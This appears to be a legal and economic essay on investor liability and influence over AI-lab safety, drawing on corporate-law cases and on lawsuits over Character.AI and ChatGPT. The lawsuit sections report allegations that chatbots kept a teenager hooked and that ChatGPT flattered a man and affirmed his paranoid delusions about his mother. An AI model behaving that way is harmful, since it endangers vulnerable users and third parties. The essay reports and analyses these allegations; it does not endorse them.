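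A parent is liable for its subsidiary's part in a cartel if it exercised "decisive influence" over how the subsidiary behaved in the market. When a parent owns all or nearly all of a subsidiary's shares, the European Commission may presume that it did. The parent then has to prove that the subsidiary acted independently.

Goldman argued that the presumption should not apply to it. The funds' stake had fallen to 84.4% before Prysmian listed its shares in May 2007, and Goldman owned only about a third of the funds. By that account, Goldman's own share of Prysmian was about 28%. But Goldman had controlled all the votes until the listing. The judges held that the presumption rests on the control that normally comes with owning a company, so having all the votes was enough.

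After Prysmian's listing, Goldman's stake fell to about 45% and later to 26%, so the Commission needed evidence that Goldman still had decisive influence. The Commission pointed to Goldman's power to appoint directors, its employees' seats on Prysmian's strategic committee, and the monthly reports it received. Goldman's appeal failed entirely. Macfarlanes' *When does an investor exercise decisive influence over a portfolio company* concludes from the case that an investor with less than half the shares can have decisive influence.

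Goldman had all the votes but much less than all the money at stake. Amazon has a very large stake in Anthropic but no ordinary vote, so the presumption would not apply to it, or to S, T or P. The Commission could still try to prove that S or T exercised decisive influence in practice, using the kind of evidence it used against Goldman, such as reading monthly reports and sitting on committees. But careful investors also do these things to find out whether something is wrong.

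EU judges have accepted that a purely financial investor, one that stays out of management altogether, may not be liable. Goldman would have had a better defence if it had been less involved in managing Prysmian.

### Delaware's controlling stockholders

In Delaware, a controlling stockholder owes duties to the company and its other stockholders. Courts used to decide whether an investor was a controlling stockholder by looking at all the circumstances. In *Basho Technologies v. Georgetown Basho Investors* (2018), a venture investor had used its contractual vetoes to stop a software company from raising money elsewhere, then made the company accept funding on the investor's terms. The Court of Chancery held that the investor had taken control and was liable for the harm to the company.

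In March 2025 Delaware adopted a statutory definition. A shareholder now counts as controlling only if it meets one of three conditions:

- It has most of the votes in the election of directors.
- It has the right to choose most of the board.
- It has at least a third of the votes and enough power over management to be in much the same position as a majority holder.

The change matters most for investors whose influence doesn't come from votes. In 2024 a Delaware judge ruled that Elon Musk had controlled Tesla when it set his pay, although he held only about 22% of its shares. A holding of that size is now too small to meet the definition of control, and an investor that relied only on vetoes, as in *Basho*, would not meet it either.

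S, T and P are not controlling stockholders, and neither are Amazon and Google at Anthropic. The OpenAI Foundation appears to be one, because it chooses OpenAI's whole board. Anthropic may have two controlling stockholders, the founders through their votes and the trust through its power to appoint directors.

Controlling stockholders are not liable for an unsafe release simply because they have control. Their main duty is not to exploit the other shareholders, for instance by selling the company an asset at an inflated price. The 2025 law also protects them from paying damages for mere carelessness.

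### How lenders won an exemption

The strongest attempt in the United States to hold a company liable for power it had not used involved a lender, Fleet Factors. Fleet had financed a cloth-printing company in Georgia, taking the plant as security. After the company stopped printing in 1981, Fleet arranged an auction of some of the plant's equipment. Environmental officials later found 700 drums of toxic chemicals and dozens of truckloads of material containing asbestos.

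CERCLA exempted lenders that held property only as security and did not take part in managing it. But in *United States v. Fleet Factors* (1990), a federal appeals court held that a lender could lose the exemption if it took part in a company's financial management enough to have the "capacity to influence" how the company handled hazardous waste, even if the lender made no decisions about the waste itself.

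The judges hoped lenders would investigate their borrowers' waste disposal more thoroughly and press them to improve it. Banks were alarmed, because most lenders can influence a borrower that is short of money. They warned that they would have to stop lending to businesses that handled dangerous materials, or leave struggling borrowers alone to avoid appearing involved. The Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule in 1992 to reassure them, but another court struck it down two years later.

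Congress settled the matter in 1996 by amending the law so that a lender counts as taking part in management only if it actually does so. An "unexercised right to control" the facility is not enough. A lender may inspect the site, require the borrower to clean it up and give advice to prevent a default, but it loses its protection if it takes over decisions about environmental compliance or the day-to-day running of the business.

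Under the 1990 test, S's veto and T's hold over computing might both have counted as a capacity to influence the lab. Under the 1996 test, neither S nor T would be liable for leaving that power unused. P would not be liable under either test. The 1996 amendment covers only lenders and only polluted property, so it wouldn't protect an AI lab's investor that decided to get involved.

### The reward for staying passive

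The table shows how each rule treats power that an investor has but doesn't use, and who gains when a court applies the rule.

| Rule | Is unused power enough? | Who mainly benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Piercing the veil | No | Creditors and victims of the company |
| Operating a polluting facility | No | The public, through the clean-up |
| English duty of care | No, unless the company has been involved before or has claimed to supervise | Employees and neighbours |
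| US control-person rules | In some courts, subject to defences | People who trade securities |
| EU decisive influence | All the votes create a presumption of use | Customers, through the deterrent effect of fines |
| Delaware's controlling stockholder | A majority of votes creates duties, but liability requires a breach | Other shareholders |
| CERCLA's rule for lenders since 1996 | No | Lenders |

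Rules that impose liability for unused power over a company mostly protect investors and markets. The American and English rules that protect people from physical harm generally require the defendant to have acted. Brazil's environmental law, under which BHP was liable for the Samarco dam, gives victims more protection.

This difference gives an investor in an AI lab a reason to stay out of safety decisions. Suppose S reads the test report, vetoes the release and gets the tests finished, which leaves a 1% chance of a $6 billion accident. If the accident happened, there is a 20% chance that a court would hold S liable for the whole loss for taking charge of testing and doing it badly. S's expected liability is therefore 0.01 × 0.2 × $6 billion, or $12 million, and the veto costs it another $5 million. S would save that $17 million by never opening the report, even though its veto would have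 halved the danger.

Sheridan and colleagues argue that companies should not stop supervising their subsidiaries in response to *Vedanta*. In their view, active risk management protects a parent's money and reputation as well as keeping it out of court. This is good advice for a parent that owns most of a mine and would suffer most of the loss from a disaster. It is less persuasive for an investor that owns 1% of a lab. Such an investor would bear little of the loss, but if it took charge of safety, it could face a claim for much more than its stake.

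The law also deters S less from seeking information than from acting. Under *Bestfoods* and the 1996 amendment, S could read every test report without becoming liable. But knowing their contents would make it harder for S to rely on some defences in securities law, and an English court might ask why S had said nothing. A cautious lawyer could easily advise S not to ask for the report.

### Whether to change the rule

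One reform would treat an investor that failed to use its power to stop a specific danger in the same way as one that used its power badly. With the same figures, if S stayed silent, it would face a 2% chance of an accident and a 20% chance of having to pay if one happened, for an expected cost of $24 million. Intervening would still cost $17 million, so S would now save money by acting. Victims would also have someone else to sue if the lab ran out of money.

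The weakness of this reform is that S could avoid paying either sum by giving up its veto. Investors would stop asking for rights over releases, and labs would gladly stop granting them. Courts would also have trouble deciding how much unused power is enough to make an investor or supplier answerable, since almost every large one has some influence over a lab. The banks' reaction to *Fleet Factors* shows what can happen when the boundary is unclear.

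Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman's 1991 paper *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* proposed a reform that avoids this problem. Each shareholder would pay part of any damages the company can't cover, in proportion to its stake. If the lab left $4 billion unpaid, an investor with 15% of the shares would owe $600 million and P would owe $4 million. Neither could reduce its bill by giving up votes. Investors would have a reason to make sure the lab had enough insurance, and insurers would want to see its safety tests.

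Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel gave the standard defence of limited liability in 1985. Because investors can lose only what they put in, they can own small stakes in many companies without watching all of them closely or worrying about how rich the other shareholders are. Hansmann and Kraakman answered that proportional liability would keep many of these advantages, since no shareholder would have to pay another's share. Collecting $4 billion from millions of people around the world could still be expensive. Their proposal would also base an investor's liability on its share of the profits rather than its power, so S would owe no more than a passive fund with the same stake.

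A more modest reform would protect investors that try to make a lab safer. Legislators could copy the 1996 amendment and say that an investor doesn't take on a duty to the public by reading test reports, asking for more tests or vetoing a release in good faith. S's cost of intervening would fall from $17 million to $5 million. Victims would lose little, because they could not have brought the claim they gave up if S had done nothing. But S would still save $5 million by staying silent, so the protection would help investors that already wanted to intervene but wouldn't give other investors a reason to do so.

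Legislators could add a narrow duty for investors that have an express veto over releases, requiring them to respond if they know that a lab has skipped its tests. An investor could give up the veto only by passing it to someone able to use it at least as well. These rules would cover investors that already have a veto, but they could not make later investors ask for one. Since clear vetoes over releases are already rare, it would be safer to start by protecting investors that intervene in good faith.

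## Lawsuits that name an AI lab's backer as a defendant

People who say that an AI company harmed them have begun to sue its backers too. Google settled one case in January 2026. In May, a court dismissed a case against Microsoft because the plaintiff had sued too late. Another case against Microsoft is in its early stages. No court has yet decided whether either backer was liable.

### Google and the maker of Character.AI

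Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users chat with invented characters, and had become deeply attached to one. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, in October 2024. She alleged that the company had designed its chatbots to keep children hooked and had failed to warn of the danger.

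Garcia also sued Google, where Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had built chatbots before leaving in 2021. She alleged that Character.AI's technology came from that work, that Google's own researchers had warned about its risks, and that Google had supplied the new company with computing power. In August 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and rehired both founders. The deal shows how close the companies were, but it can't have contributed to Sewell's death, which happened six months earlier. Google replied that the two companies were entirely separate and that it had not designed or managed the app.

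In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed, including claims against Google. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong. Garcia argued, among other things, that Google was liable as the maker of a component. A company that supplies a sound component isn't normally liable for what someone else builds with it, but it can be if it was substantially involved in integrating the component into the product and this made the product defective. The judge thought Garcia had alleged enough to meet that standard. She also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies while knowing that the app was dangerous.

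Backer T would have a good defense against the component theory if it only rented ordinary computing to the lab. The aiding claim is a greater risk to T, because ordinary services can count as help if the supplier knows what they are being used for.

Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and several brought by other families, on undisclosed terms. Companies settle for many reasons, including to avoid the cost of a trial or a grieving parent's testimony, so the settlement does little to show whether Google was at fault. Judge Conway's ruling remains the main guide to how an American court might treat an AI company's technology supplier, but it is one trial judge's view of untested allegations, and other judges do not have to follow it.

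### Microsoft and the release of GPT-4o

Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their Connecticut home in August 2025. For months he had told ChatGPT that people were spying on him. According to his mother's estate, the chatbot agreed that her printer was a surveillance device and that she had tried to poison him through his car's vents. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*, note that the chats he made public contain no discussion of killing her. The estate says OpenAI has refused to hand over the rest.

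First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Microsoft in San Francisco on 11 December 2025. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* describes the suit as the first against an AI company to allege harm to a third party. Adams had never used ChatGPT, so she had not accepted its risks even nominally, by agreeing to its terms of service.

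The estate alleges that Altman overrode his safety team's objections and squeezed months of testing into a week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google product. OpenAI has denied cutting corners. The estate also alleges that Microsoft reviewed the model and approved its release "despite knowing safety testing had been truncated". According to Carrier Management (2025), the complaint also says that Microsoft "directly benefited from GPT-4o's commercialization". The article cites GPT-4o's system card, the document in which OpenAI described the model's risks and tests, as public evidence that Microsoft was involved. In it, OpenAI thanked Microsoft's Bing and safety teams "for their partnership on safe deployment".

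The fact that Microsoft was thanked doesn't prove that it could have stopped the release or knew how short the tests had been. The minutes of the two companies' joint Deployment Safety Board would be much better evidence, if the board reviewed this model. Microsoft made no immediate comment on the lawsuit, and there is no published account of its formal answer.

Even if Microsoft approved GPT-4o knowing that its tests were incomplete, the estate still has to connect that approval to the killing. OpenAI released the model in May 2024, 15 months before Adams died. It changed the model during that time, and in April 2025 it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Microsoft can argue that it approved a different version, and that a few more weeks of testing in 2024 would not have revealed how months of conversation could affect a man losing touch with reality. The estate's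 best reply is probably that OpenAI's safety team had asked for more time because nobody knew what the model would do.

The same law firm had sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025 over the suicide of a 16-year-old, Adam Raine, without naming Microsoft. Other lawyers have since brought similar claims against Microsoft. In March 2026, the firm of a former New Jersey attorney general sued OpenAI and Microsoft on behalf of a Pennsylvania woman, accusing them of rushing ChatGPT to market without adequate safeguards (Redmond, 2026, *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*).

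Adams's case is one of more than a dozen that California has grouped before one San Francisco judge, Ethan Schulman. Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* explains that the cases share questions of fact and law about GPT-4o. By August 2026, the judge had approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). No ruling on Microsoft's liability has been reported.

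Soelberg's estate is suing OpenAI separately in federal court. In April 2026 the judge refused OpenAI's request to dismiss that case or pause it while the California one continues. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT encouraged harm to others was a different question from whether it encouraged self-harm, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He did not rule on Microsoft's conduct.

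### What Microsoft knew about OpenAI's promises

Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. In his lawsuit, he said he gave the money on condition that OpenAI remain a non-profit and share its technology openly. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman of breaking those conditions and Microsoft of helping them by investing in OpenAI's commercial business.

Under California law, a person aids and abets a breach of duty if they know that someone else's conduct is a breach and give that person substantial assistance or encouragement. The helper must actually know of the specific wrong. A hunch "that something fishy was going on" isn't enough, but a plaintiff can prove actual knowledge with circumstantial evidence.

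Microsoft asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to reject the claim before trial, arguing that it knew of no duty to Musk. She refused on 15 January 2026, and FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* sets out the evidence that persuaded her:

- In 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that its leaders could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back".
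- Notes of a Microsoft meeting in October 2020 record a worry about getting "caught up in something", and Satya Nadella's remark that Microsoft needed to think through Musk's view of a closed OpenAI.
- In 2022 OpenAI shared restructuring plans with Microsoft. One aim was to remove the non-profit "from formal control".

Microsoft also had evidence in its favour. OpenAI had assured it in their contracts that the deals would not break any obligation to anyone else, and no witness had testified to telling Microsoft about a duty to Musk. The judge thought a jury should weigh the two sides' evidence. Because she had to read the facts in the way most favourable to Musk, she decided only that a reasonable jury could conclude that Microsoft knew of a breach, not that it did know.

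In his email, Scott asked the question a careful investor should ask. Microsoft then invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. If Scott had never wondered about the donors, Musk would have had a weaker case. The law on aiding can therefore treat an investor that notices a problem and carries on more harshly than one that never thinks about it. That is often morally right, but it also gives companies a reason to tell executives not to put their doubts in writing.

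Microsoft disputed only that it had the required knowledge, so the judge did not have to decide whether investing in a company counts as substantial assistance. In *Casey v. U.S. Bank* (2005), a California appeals court said that a bank's ordinary transactions could qualify if the bank actually knew they were helping a customer commit a particular wrong. An investor's money could presumably qualify under the same condition.

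The case went to trial in spring 2026, and on 18 May a nine-person advisory jury took about two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the claim against Microsoft along with the others (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk said he had discovered the alleged wrongdoing only in 2023, after Microsoft's $10 billion deal, but in September 2020 he had written publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". The cut-off dates for his three claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

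Musk promised to appeal to the federal appeals court for the western states. His company xAI did file an appeal over the summer, but in a separate lawsuit about trade secrets. He may struggle to overturn the verdict, because appeals courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact and the judge said substantial evidence supported this one. Unless he succeeds, no court will decide whether Microsoft knew of a breach.

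### Approval, knowledge, parts and profit

| Case | What the backer allegedly did | What it allegedly knew | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia | Google supplied technology and computing | Its own researchers had warned about such chatbots | Settled in January 2026 |
| Adams | Microsoft approved GPT-4o and profited from it | OpenAI had cut the tests short | Awaiting trial, with no reported ruling on Microsoft |
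| Musk | Microsoft funded OpenAI's commercial business | OpenAI's leaders were breaking a duty to donors | Dismissed as too late in May 2026 |

Profit alone has been the weakest basis for suing a backer. Musk also claimed that Microsoft had unjustly enriched itself, but Gonzalez Rogers threw that claim out before trial because Musk had no evidence that Microsoft had benefited directly from him. He could still have asked for Microsoft's gains, but only as a remedy for aiding a breach. The victim of an AI accident would have the same difficulty with Fund P, because its profits come from the lab's business, not from the victim.

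The Adams estate has also sued 20 unnamed OpenAI employees and investors. These are placeholders, like the "Does" in California's suit, and including them doesn't suggest that owning shares is enough to make an investor liable.

A backer's approval of a product helps a plaintiff more than its funding does, because approval shows that the backer had a chance to consider that particular product. Approval matters most in negligence claims, where the estate needs to prove only that Microsoft should have known of the danger. The estate must also show that Microsoft owed Adams a duty of care. Her son used OpenAI's own app, so Microsoft wasn't his supplier in the ordinary sense, but it may have taken on a duty of care if it agreed to check the model.

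### Whether an unused power could be enough

Google and Microsoft are both accused of actively contributing, by supplying, approving or paying. Suppose instead that Backer S knows the managers have cut the tests short and silently lets its veto lapse. Backer S would probably not be liable for aiding and abetting, because knowing about a wrong and not stopping it is generally not assistance unless the person already had a duty to act. In *Fiol v. Doellstedt* (1996), a California appeals court held that a supervisor who knew of workplace harassment and failed to prevent it had not aided it.

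California product law less clearly favors S. A company outside the usual chain of manufacturers and sellers can be strictly liable for a defective product, meaning liable without proof of fault. To be liable, it must benefit financially from the product's sale, play a necessary part in bringing it to market, and control, or have "a substantial ability to influence", how it is made or distributed. In *Bay Summit v. Shell Oil* (1996), the court applied that test to Shell, which had made the plastic for pipes in a leaky plumbing system. The leaks came from fittings made by other companies, but Shell had promoted the whole system.

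The third condition concerns what a company could have done, so an unused veto might satisfy it. S would still have a defence under the second, because failing to object doesn't bring a product to market. T plays a necessary part by running the model and is paid for it, but it could argue that it has little influence over how the lab designs or tests its models. P has no such influence. A court would also have to accept that an AI model is a product. Judge Conway accepted this for parts of the Character.AI app, but judges elsewhere may disagree.

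The Adams estate's complaint would fit this test quite well because it emphasizes Microsoft's profit and its help in bringing GPT-4o to market. Much may depend on whether OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to release the model. If OpenAI could release it unless Microsoft objected, what the estate calls approval may have been only a failure to object, and Judge Schulman would have to decide whether a backer can be liable for that.

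## Whether an influential investor should stay or sell

An investor that dislikes the risks a lab is taking, or fears a lawsuit over them, can sell its shares or keep them and try to change the lab. If it sells, it no longer profits from the danger, but it usually loses its influence too. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and staying to try to change things "voice". Unhappy customers exit by buying elsewhere, and unhappy members of an organisation exit by leaving it.

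Hirschman saw that managers take a complaint more seriously if the person making it could leave. But when leaving is easy, the people who care most are often the first to go, and the organisation loses its best critics.

### How little selling changes

When one investor sells shares to another, the company's cash doesn't change. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, describe two ways the sale could still affect the company. The new owner could use its votes to demand better behaviour, but this is unlikely if the seller left because of concerns about the company's conduct, since the buyer is probably less concerned. The sale could also lower the share price. That would raise the company's cost of capital, the return it has to offer investors, so it could afford fewer projects.

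Their formula for the second effect depends on how much money socially conscious investors have, how many companies they avoid, and how closely those companies' shares move with the rest of the market. In the United States, such investors held less than 2% of stock market wealth and avoided about a quarter of companies. The avoided shares moved so closely with the rest of the market that other investors needed hardly any discount to buy them. Divestment therefore changed the cost of capital by only 0.44 basis points (0.0044 percentage points), or $44,000 a year on a $1 billion project. Socially conscious investors would need to hold more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect.

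These figures describe large groups of listed companies. A young lab that needs billions from a few backers is more vulnerable if one of them refuses to invest. But a refusal achieves little if other investors are waiting. Investors wanted several times as many shares as Anthropic offered in its listing, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Berk and van Binsbergen think investors do more good by funding useful projects that lose money, because nobody else will pay for them. At an AI lab, these might include safety research that doesn't help sell anything.

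### When voting works better

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares selling shares with voting them. In its model, a company can keep polluting or pay to become clean. Investors care about their own money but give some weight to other people's welfare. An investor with a weight of 1% would give up one cent to bring other people a total of one dollar of benefit.

The chemical company DuPont illustrates the model. In 1984 it could either burn waste containing the toxic chemical PFOA for $19 million or release the chemical into the Ohio River, which would do $350 million of damage. DuPont chose to release it. The Bronfman family then owned about 20% of the company. The table compares the family with an investor who has $500,000 spread across the whole stock market, and therefore owns about a hundred-millionth of every company.

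| | Family with 20% | Small investor |
|---|---|---|
| Own loss if DuPont burns the waste | 20% × $19 million = $3.8 million | $0.19 |
| Other shareholders' loss | $15.2 million | About $19 million |
| Net gain to everyone else | $350 million − $15.2 million = $334.8 million | About $331 million |
| Weight needed to vote for burning | 3.8 ÷ 334.8 = 1.1% | Less than a billionth |

The calculation is hypothetical, and there is no evidence that the family took part in DuPont's decision. But it shows why voting can work so well. If the majority votes to burn the waste, all the shareholders split the cost, so each small investor can bring about a huge benefit for a few cents. If most investors care even slightly about other people and get a binding vote, they will choose what is best for society.

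Selling requires investors to care much more about others than voting does. If a tenth of investors refuse to own polluting companies, those companies' value falls by only a tenth of the cost of cleaning up, because other investors buy the shares. If every company faced DuPont's choice, nobody would sell unless some investors gave other people's welfare a weight of at least three-quarters of 19/350, or about 4%. Selling can do better than voting only if most investors don't care about others at all, because the majority would then vote to pollute.

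The same method implies that the investors with the most influence over a lab also have the most to lose by using it for safety. In the invented case, finishing the tests would prevent $60 million of expected harm. Suppose the shareholders would bear the whole $10 million cost of the delay. An investor with 15% of the lab would lose $1.5 million and everyone else would gain a net $51.5 million, so the investor would support the delay only if it gave other people's gains a weight above 2.9%. Fund P, with 0.1%, would need a weight of only 0.02%.

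The model assumes that shareholders can vote on the decision and that everyone knows how much harm it will do. Neither is true when a lab decides whether to release an AI system. At Anthropic, the outcome of even a binding vote would depend on how much the founders care about the public, because they hold a majority.

### Holding shares as a reward

An investor can also make its ownership conditional on how a company behaves. *Socially Responsible Divestment* (Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier, 2023) compares excluding every company in a harmful industry with "tilting", which means holding shares in those companies that have taken steps to reduce the harm. Blanket exclusion gives managers no reason to reduce the harm, because investors will avoid the company anyway. Tilting rewards managers who do so with a higher share price.

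Tilting may fail if the public can't see a company's improvement, even when the investor could find out about it privately. This is a problem with AI labs because outsiders rarely know whether managers finished a safety test. An investor could avoid this problem by asking for something the public can see, such as a published report by an outside evaluator.

Edmans and colleagues are more cautious in the current version of the paper. Buying a reformed company's shares helps it expand, so the company may do more harm in total. Reform also happens only if the investor's social concern is moderate. An investor that cares too much will stay away even after the company reforms, and managers who expect this have no reason to reform. Publishing more about a company's conduct can also discourage reform, because the share price then reflects the cost of reform more fully.

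An investor can't use its shares to bargain for better testing if the lab's testing wouldn't affect whether it stays or sells. This is true of an investor with no objection to the lab's risks, which will stay anyway, and of one that objects to the lab's existence, which will sell anyway.

### How often engagement works

Investors call private pressure on a company's managers "engagement". *Active ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015) studied an investment manager's private records of its engagements to change American companies' environmental, social and governance practices. The records covered 2,152 engagements at 613 companies between 1999 and 2009, according to portfolio institutional's *Active Ownership* (2018). The manager succeeded in 18% of them, typically after two or three rounds of contact and about a year and a half.

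Attempts were more likely to succeed at companies that worried about their reputation and were able to change. On environmental and social subjects, attempts also succeeded more often when several investors worked together. Share prices did unusually well after successful attempts and about as expected after failed ones, so there is little sign that asking companies to change hurts shareholders. But companies might have made some of the changes anyway, and the success rate depends on what the manager recorded as a success.

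Later research also favours working together. E4S's *Active Ownership* (2022) cites a 2021 study by the same economists of investors who approached companies jointly. Returns were 3% to 9% higher than expected when one investor led the discussions or the joint effort succeeded. Formal votes have also become more effective. Broccardo and colleagues note that 20% of environmental and social shareholder proposals won a majority in 2021, up from 3% in 2016. In 2021, Engine No. 1, a small fund that owned about 0.02% of the oil company Exxon, persuaded other shareholders to elect three of its candidates to the board. A similar campaign at Anthropic would fail if the founders opposed it.

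Many funds that describe themselves as responsible make little effort to change the companies they invest in. *Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior* (2023) points out that choosing companies with good records is cheaper than changing bad ones, and that such funds may lack the staff and expertise for engagement.

An 18% success rate would be high enough to justify many attempts, because asking takes little effort. The delay is a more serious problem for AI, because a lab can release several models in a year and a half, though that may be soon enough to improve how the lab tests its models in general.

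### Investors who paid for influence over safety

In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI was still purely a non-profit, so the grant bought no shares. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from influencing OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. It had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on spreading AI widely, which it thought could be dangerous.

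Karnofsky stayed on OpenAI's board until 2021. During that time, OpenAI published a charter promising to stop competing with a careful rival that got close to AGI first, created its capped-profit business, and took Microsoft's first $1 billion. Nobody has shown publicly that Karnofsky changed any of these decisions. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board in 2021 and voted to dismiss Sam Altman two years later, but this doesn't show that the grant caused her appointment or her vote.

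Critics object that the grant gave OpenAI the approval of people known for worrying about AI, which may have helped it to recruit. They also point to a conflict of interest that Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time. Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. The money probably did little to speed OpenAI up, because other donors had already pledged far more. For the same reason, threatening to withdraw it would have given Karnofsky little leverage.

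Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was an early investor in DeepMind, which Google later bought. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first big funding round, which raised $124 million, and Asianet Newsable still lists him as an Anthropic investor. He has said that he invests in AI companies partly to have influence with their founders and partly to displace investors who don't care about safety.

Tallinn has since been sceptical about what such arrangements can achieve. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. During OpenAI's leadership crisis that November, he said it had exposed the weakness of voluntary governance schemes and that the world should not rely on them. Anthropic has an independent trust and a public purpose, but its founders designed both, and it is unclear whether Tallinn's money influenced either.

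Whether Tallinn's investment in Anthropic did good or harm depends on whether other investors would have funded the company without him. If they would have, he displaced them and hardly sped it up. Otherwise, he helped launch another competitor in the race he wanted to slow down. Critics have a stronger case against Tallinn than against Open Philanthropy, because Anthropic in 2021 was a new company with no product, and money from an investor who believed in it may have mattered a great deal.

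### Voice without votes

An investor without votes can still talk to managers, other investors, customers and officials. Anthropic's investors, for example, used such contacts during the lab's 2026 dispute with the US Defense Department, when keeping to one of its principles became expensive.

The Pentagon wanted AI companies to permit all lawful uses of their models. Anthropic refused to let Claude power autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, which he said would force government contractors to stop using its technology altogether.

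In March, seven people told Reuters that some investors feared Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon could devastate its business (*Anthropic investors push to de-escalate Pentagon clash over AI safeguards*). Amodei talked to Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, while the venture capital firms Lightspeed and ICONIQ contacted other Anthropic executives. Investors repeated their support for Anthropic but urged it to find a solution, and some complained that Amodei had antagonised officials. Some thought he could not be seen to give in, because employees and customers admired his stand. Reuters did not report that any investor had asked Anthropic to drop its two restrictions.

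Most backers kept quiet in public. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*, reported that Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the dispute came up at a meeting with Hegseth. One investor said that Anthropic itself had asked for silence, and another feared making things worse. According to Reuters' *Big Tech Group Supports Anthropic in Pentagon Fight* (2026), an industry group whose members include Amazon and Nvidia did write to express concern about the threatened label, but it didn't name Anthropic.

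It is fair to say that investors pressed Anthropic to compromise, but not that they told it to abandon its limits. They worried mainly about lost sales, and a compromise might well have weakened the limits. They did not end the dispute, and in October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider a 2–1 ruling on the label, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

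Amazon seems to have pushed towards restraint three months after the investors' appeals. According to Masnick (2026), a critic of the government's response, Amazon told officials about a jailbreak that could get round the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic shut down access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had just released. If this account is right, a shareholder with no votes helped take two models off the market. Amazon's motives may have been mixed, because it also sells competing AI, as Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*.

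### Selling before and after the listing

Before November 2026, an investor who wanted to sell shares in Anthropic had to find a private buyer and often needed the company's agreement. The simplest form of exit was to refuse to join the next funding round, which could hurt Anthropic directly because it would have to find the money elsewhere.

The listing will eventually make selling much easier. Boston 25 News' *A glossary to help understand what happens in an initial public offering* reports that holders of almost all the shares agreed not to sell for 180 days, and that the founders and some others agreed to 365. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reports exceptions that could let up to 316 million shares go on sale on the first day and about 1.6 billion within 76 days, many of them belonging to employees. Up to about 7 billion more could follow in stages by the 180th day,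 in mid-May 2027.

Until its lock-up ends, Amazon can threaten to sell its shares later but cannot sell them. Even then, it would struggle to sell quickly because it owns more than 1.9 billion shares, almost twice the 980 million in the public offering. If news of its plans lowered the price by $5 before it had sold anything, its holding would lose nearly $10 billion. The threat is therefore alarming for Anthropic's other shareholders and employees, but also expensive for Amazon.

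Amazon's shares gain votes when it sells them, so the buyers would together have roughly a tenth of the votes on general matters. They could not outvote the founders, and they might care less about safety than an investor that sold over safety concerns. But they might be more independent than Amazon, since a pension fund doesn't need Anthropic to buy computing from it or supply it with a model to sell.

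Amazon could sell all its shares in Anthropic and still supply it with computing. It would then give up part of its profit from a dangerous model while still helping to run it. Refusing to offer the model on its cloud would probably have more effect than selling the shares. Broccardo and colleagues similarly conclude that when other investors readily buy any shares put up for sale, an activist does better to persuade a company's customers to boycott it than to persuade its investors to sell.

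The listing also creates a problem for investors with inside information. Under US law, an investor that learns in confidence that a lab has skipped its tests generally can't use that information to sell the lab's listed shares before it is public. Backer S, which has read the report, may therefore have to wait until someone publishes the facts, while Fund P, which has no inside information, can sell whenever it likes.

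### When staying is defensible

Almost any investor can say it is staying to do good. The claim is hard to disprove, and it suits an investor that simply wants to keep its profits. Four conditions make the claim more believable.

The investor should write down what it wants the lab to change, such as finishing every promised safety test before a release. Otherwise it can count any friendly meeting as progress. Open Philanthropy's aim of improving OpenAI's approach to safety was sincere, but so broad that it is hard to say whether its grant achieved it.

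An investor who stays needs a way to act if the managers refuse its requests. S has a veto, and T can refuse to provide extra computing. Google had unusually good leverage while Anthropic still needed Google's later payments, provided that the contract let Google attach conditions to them. An investor with only a polite relationship with the managers has less reason to think that staying will help.

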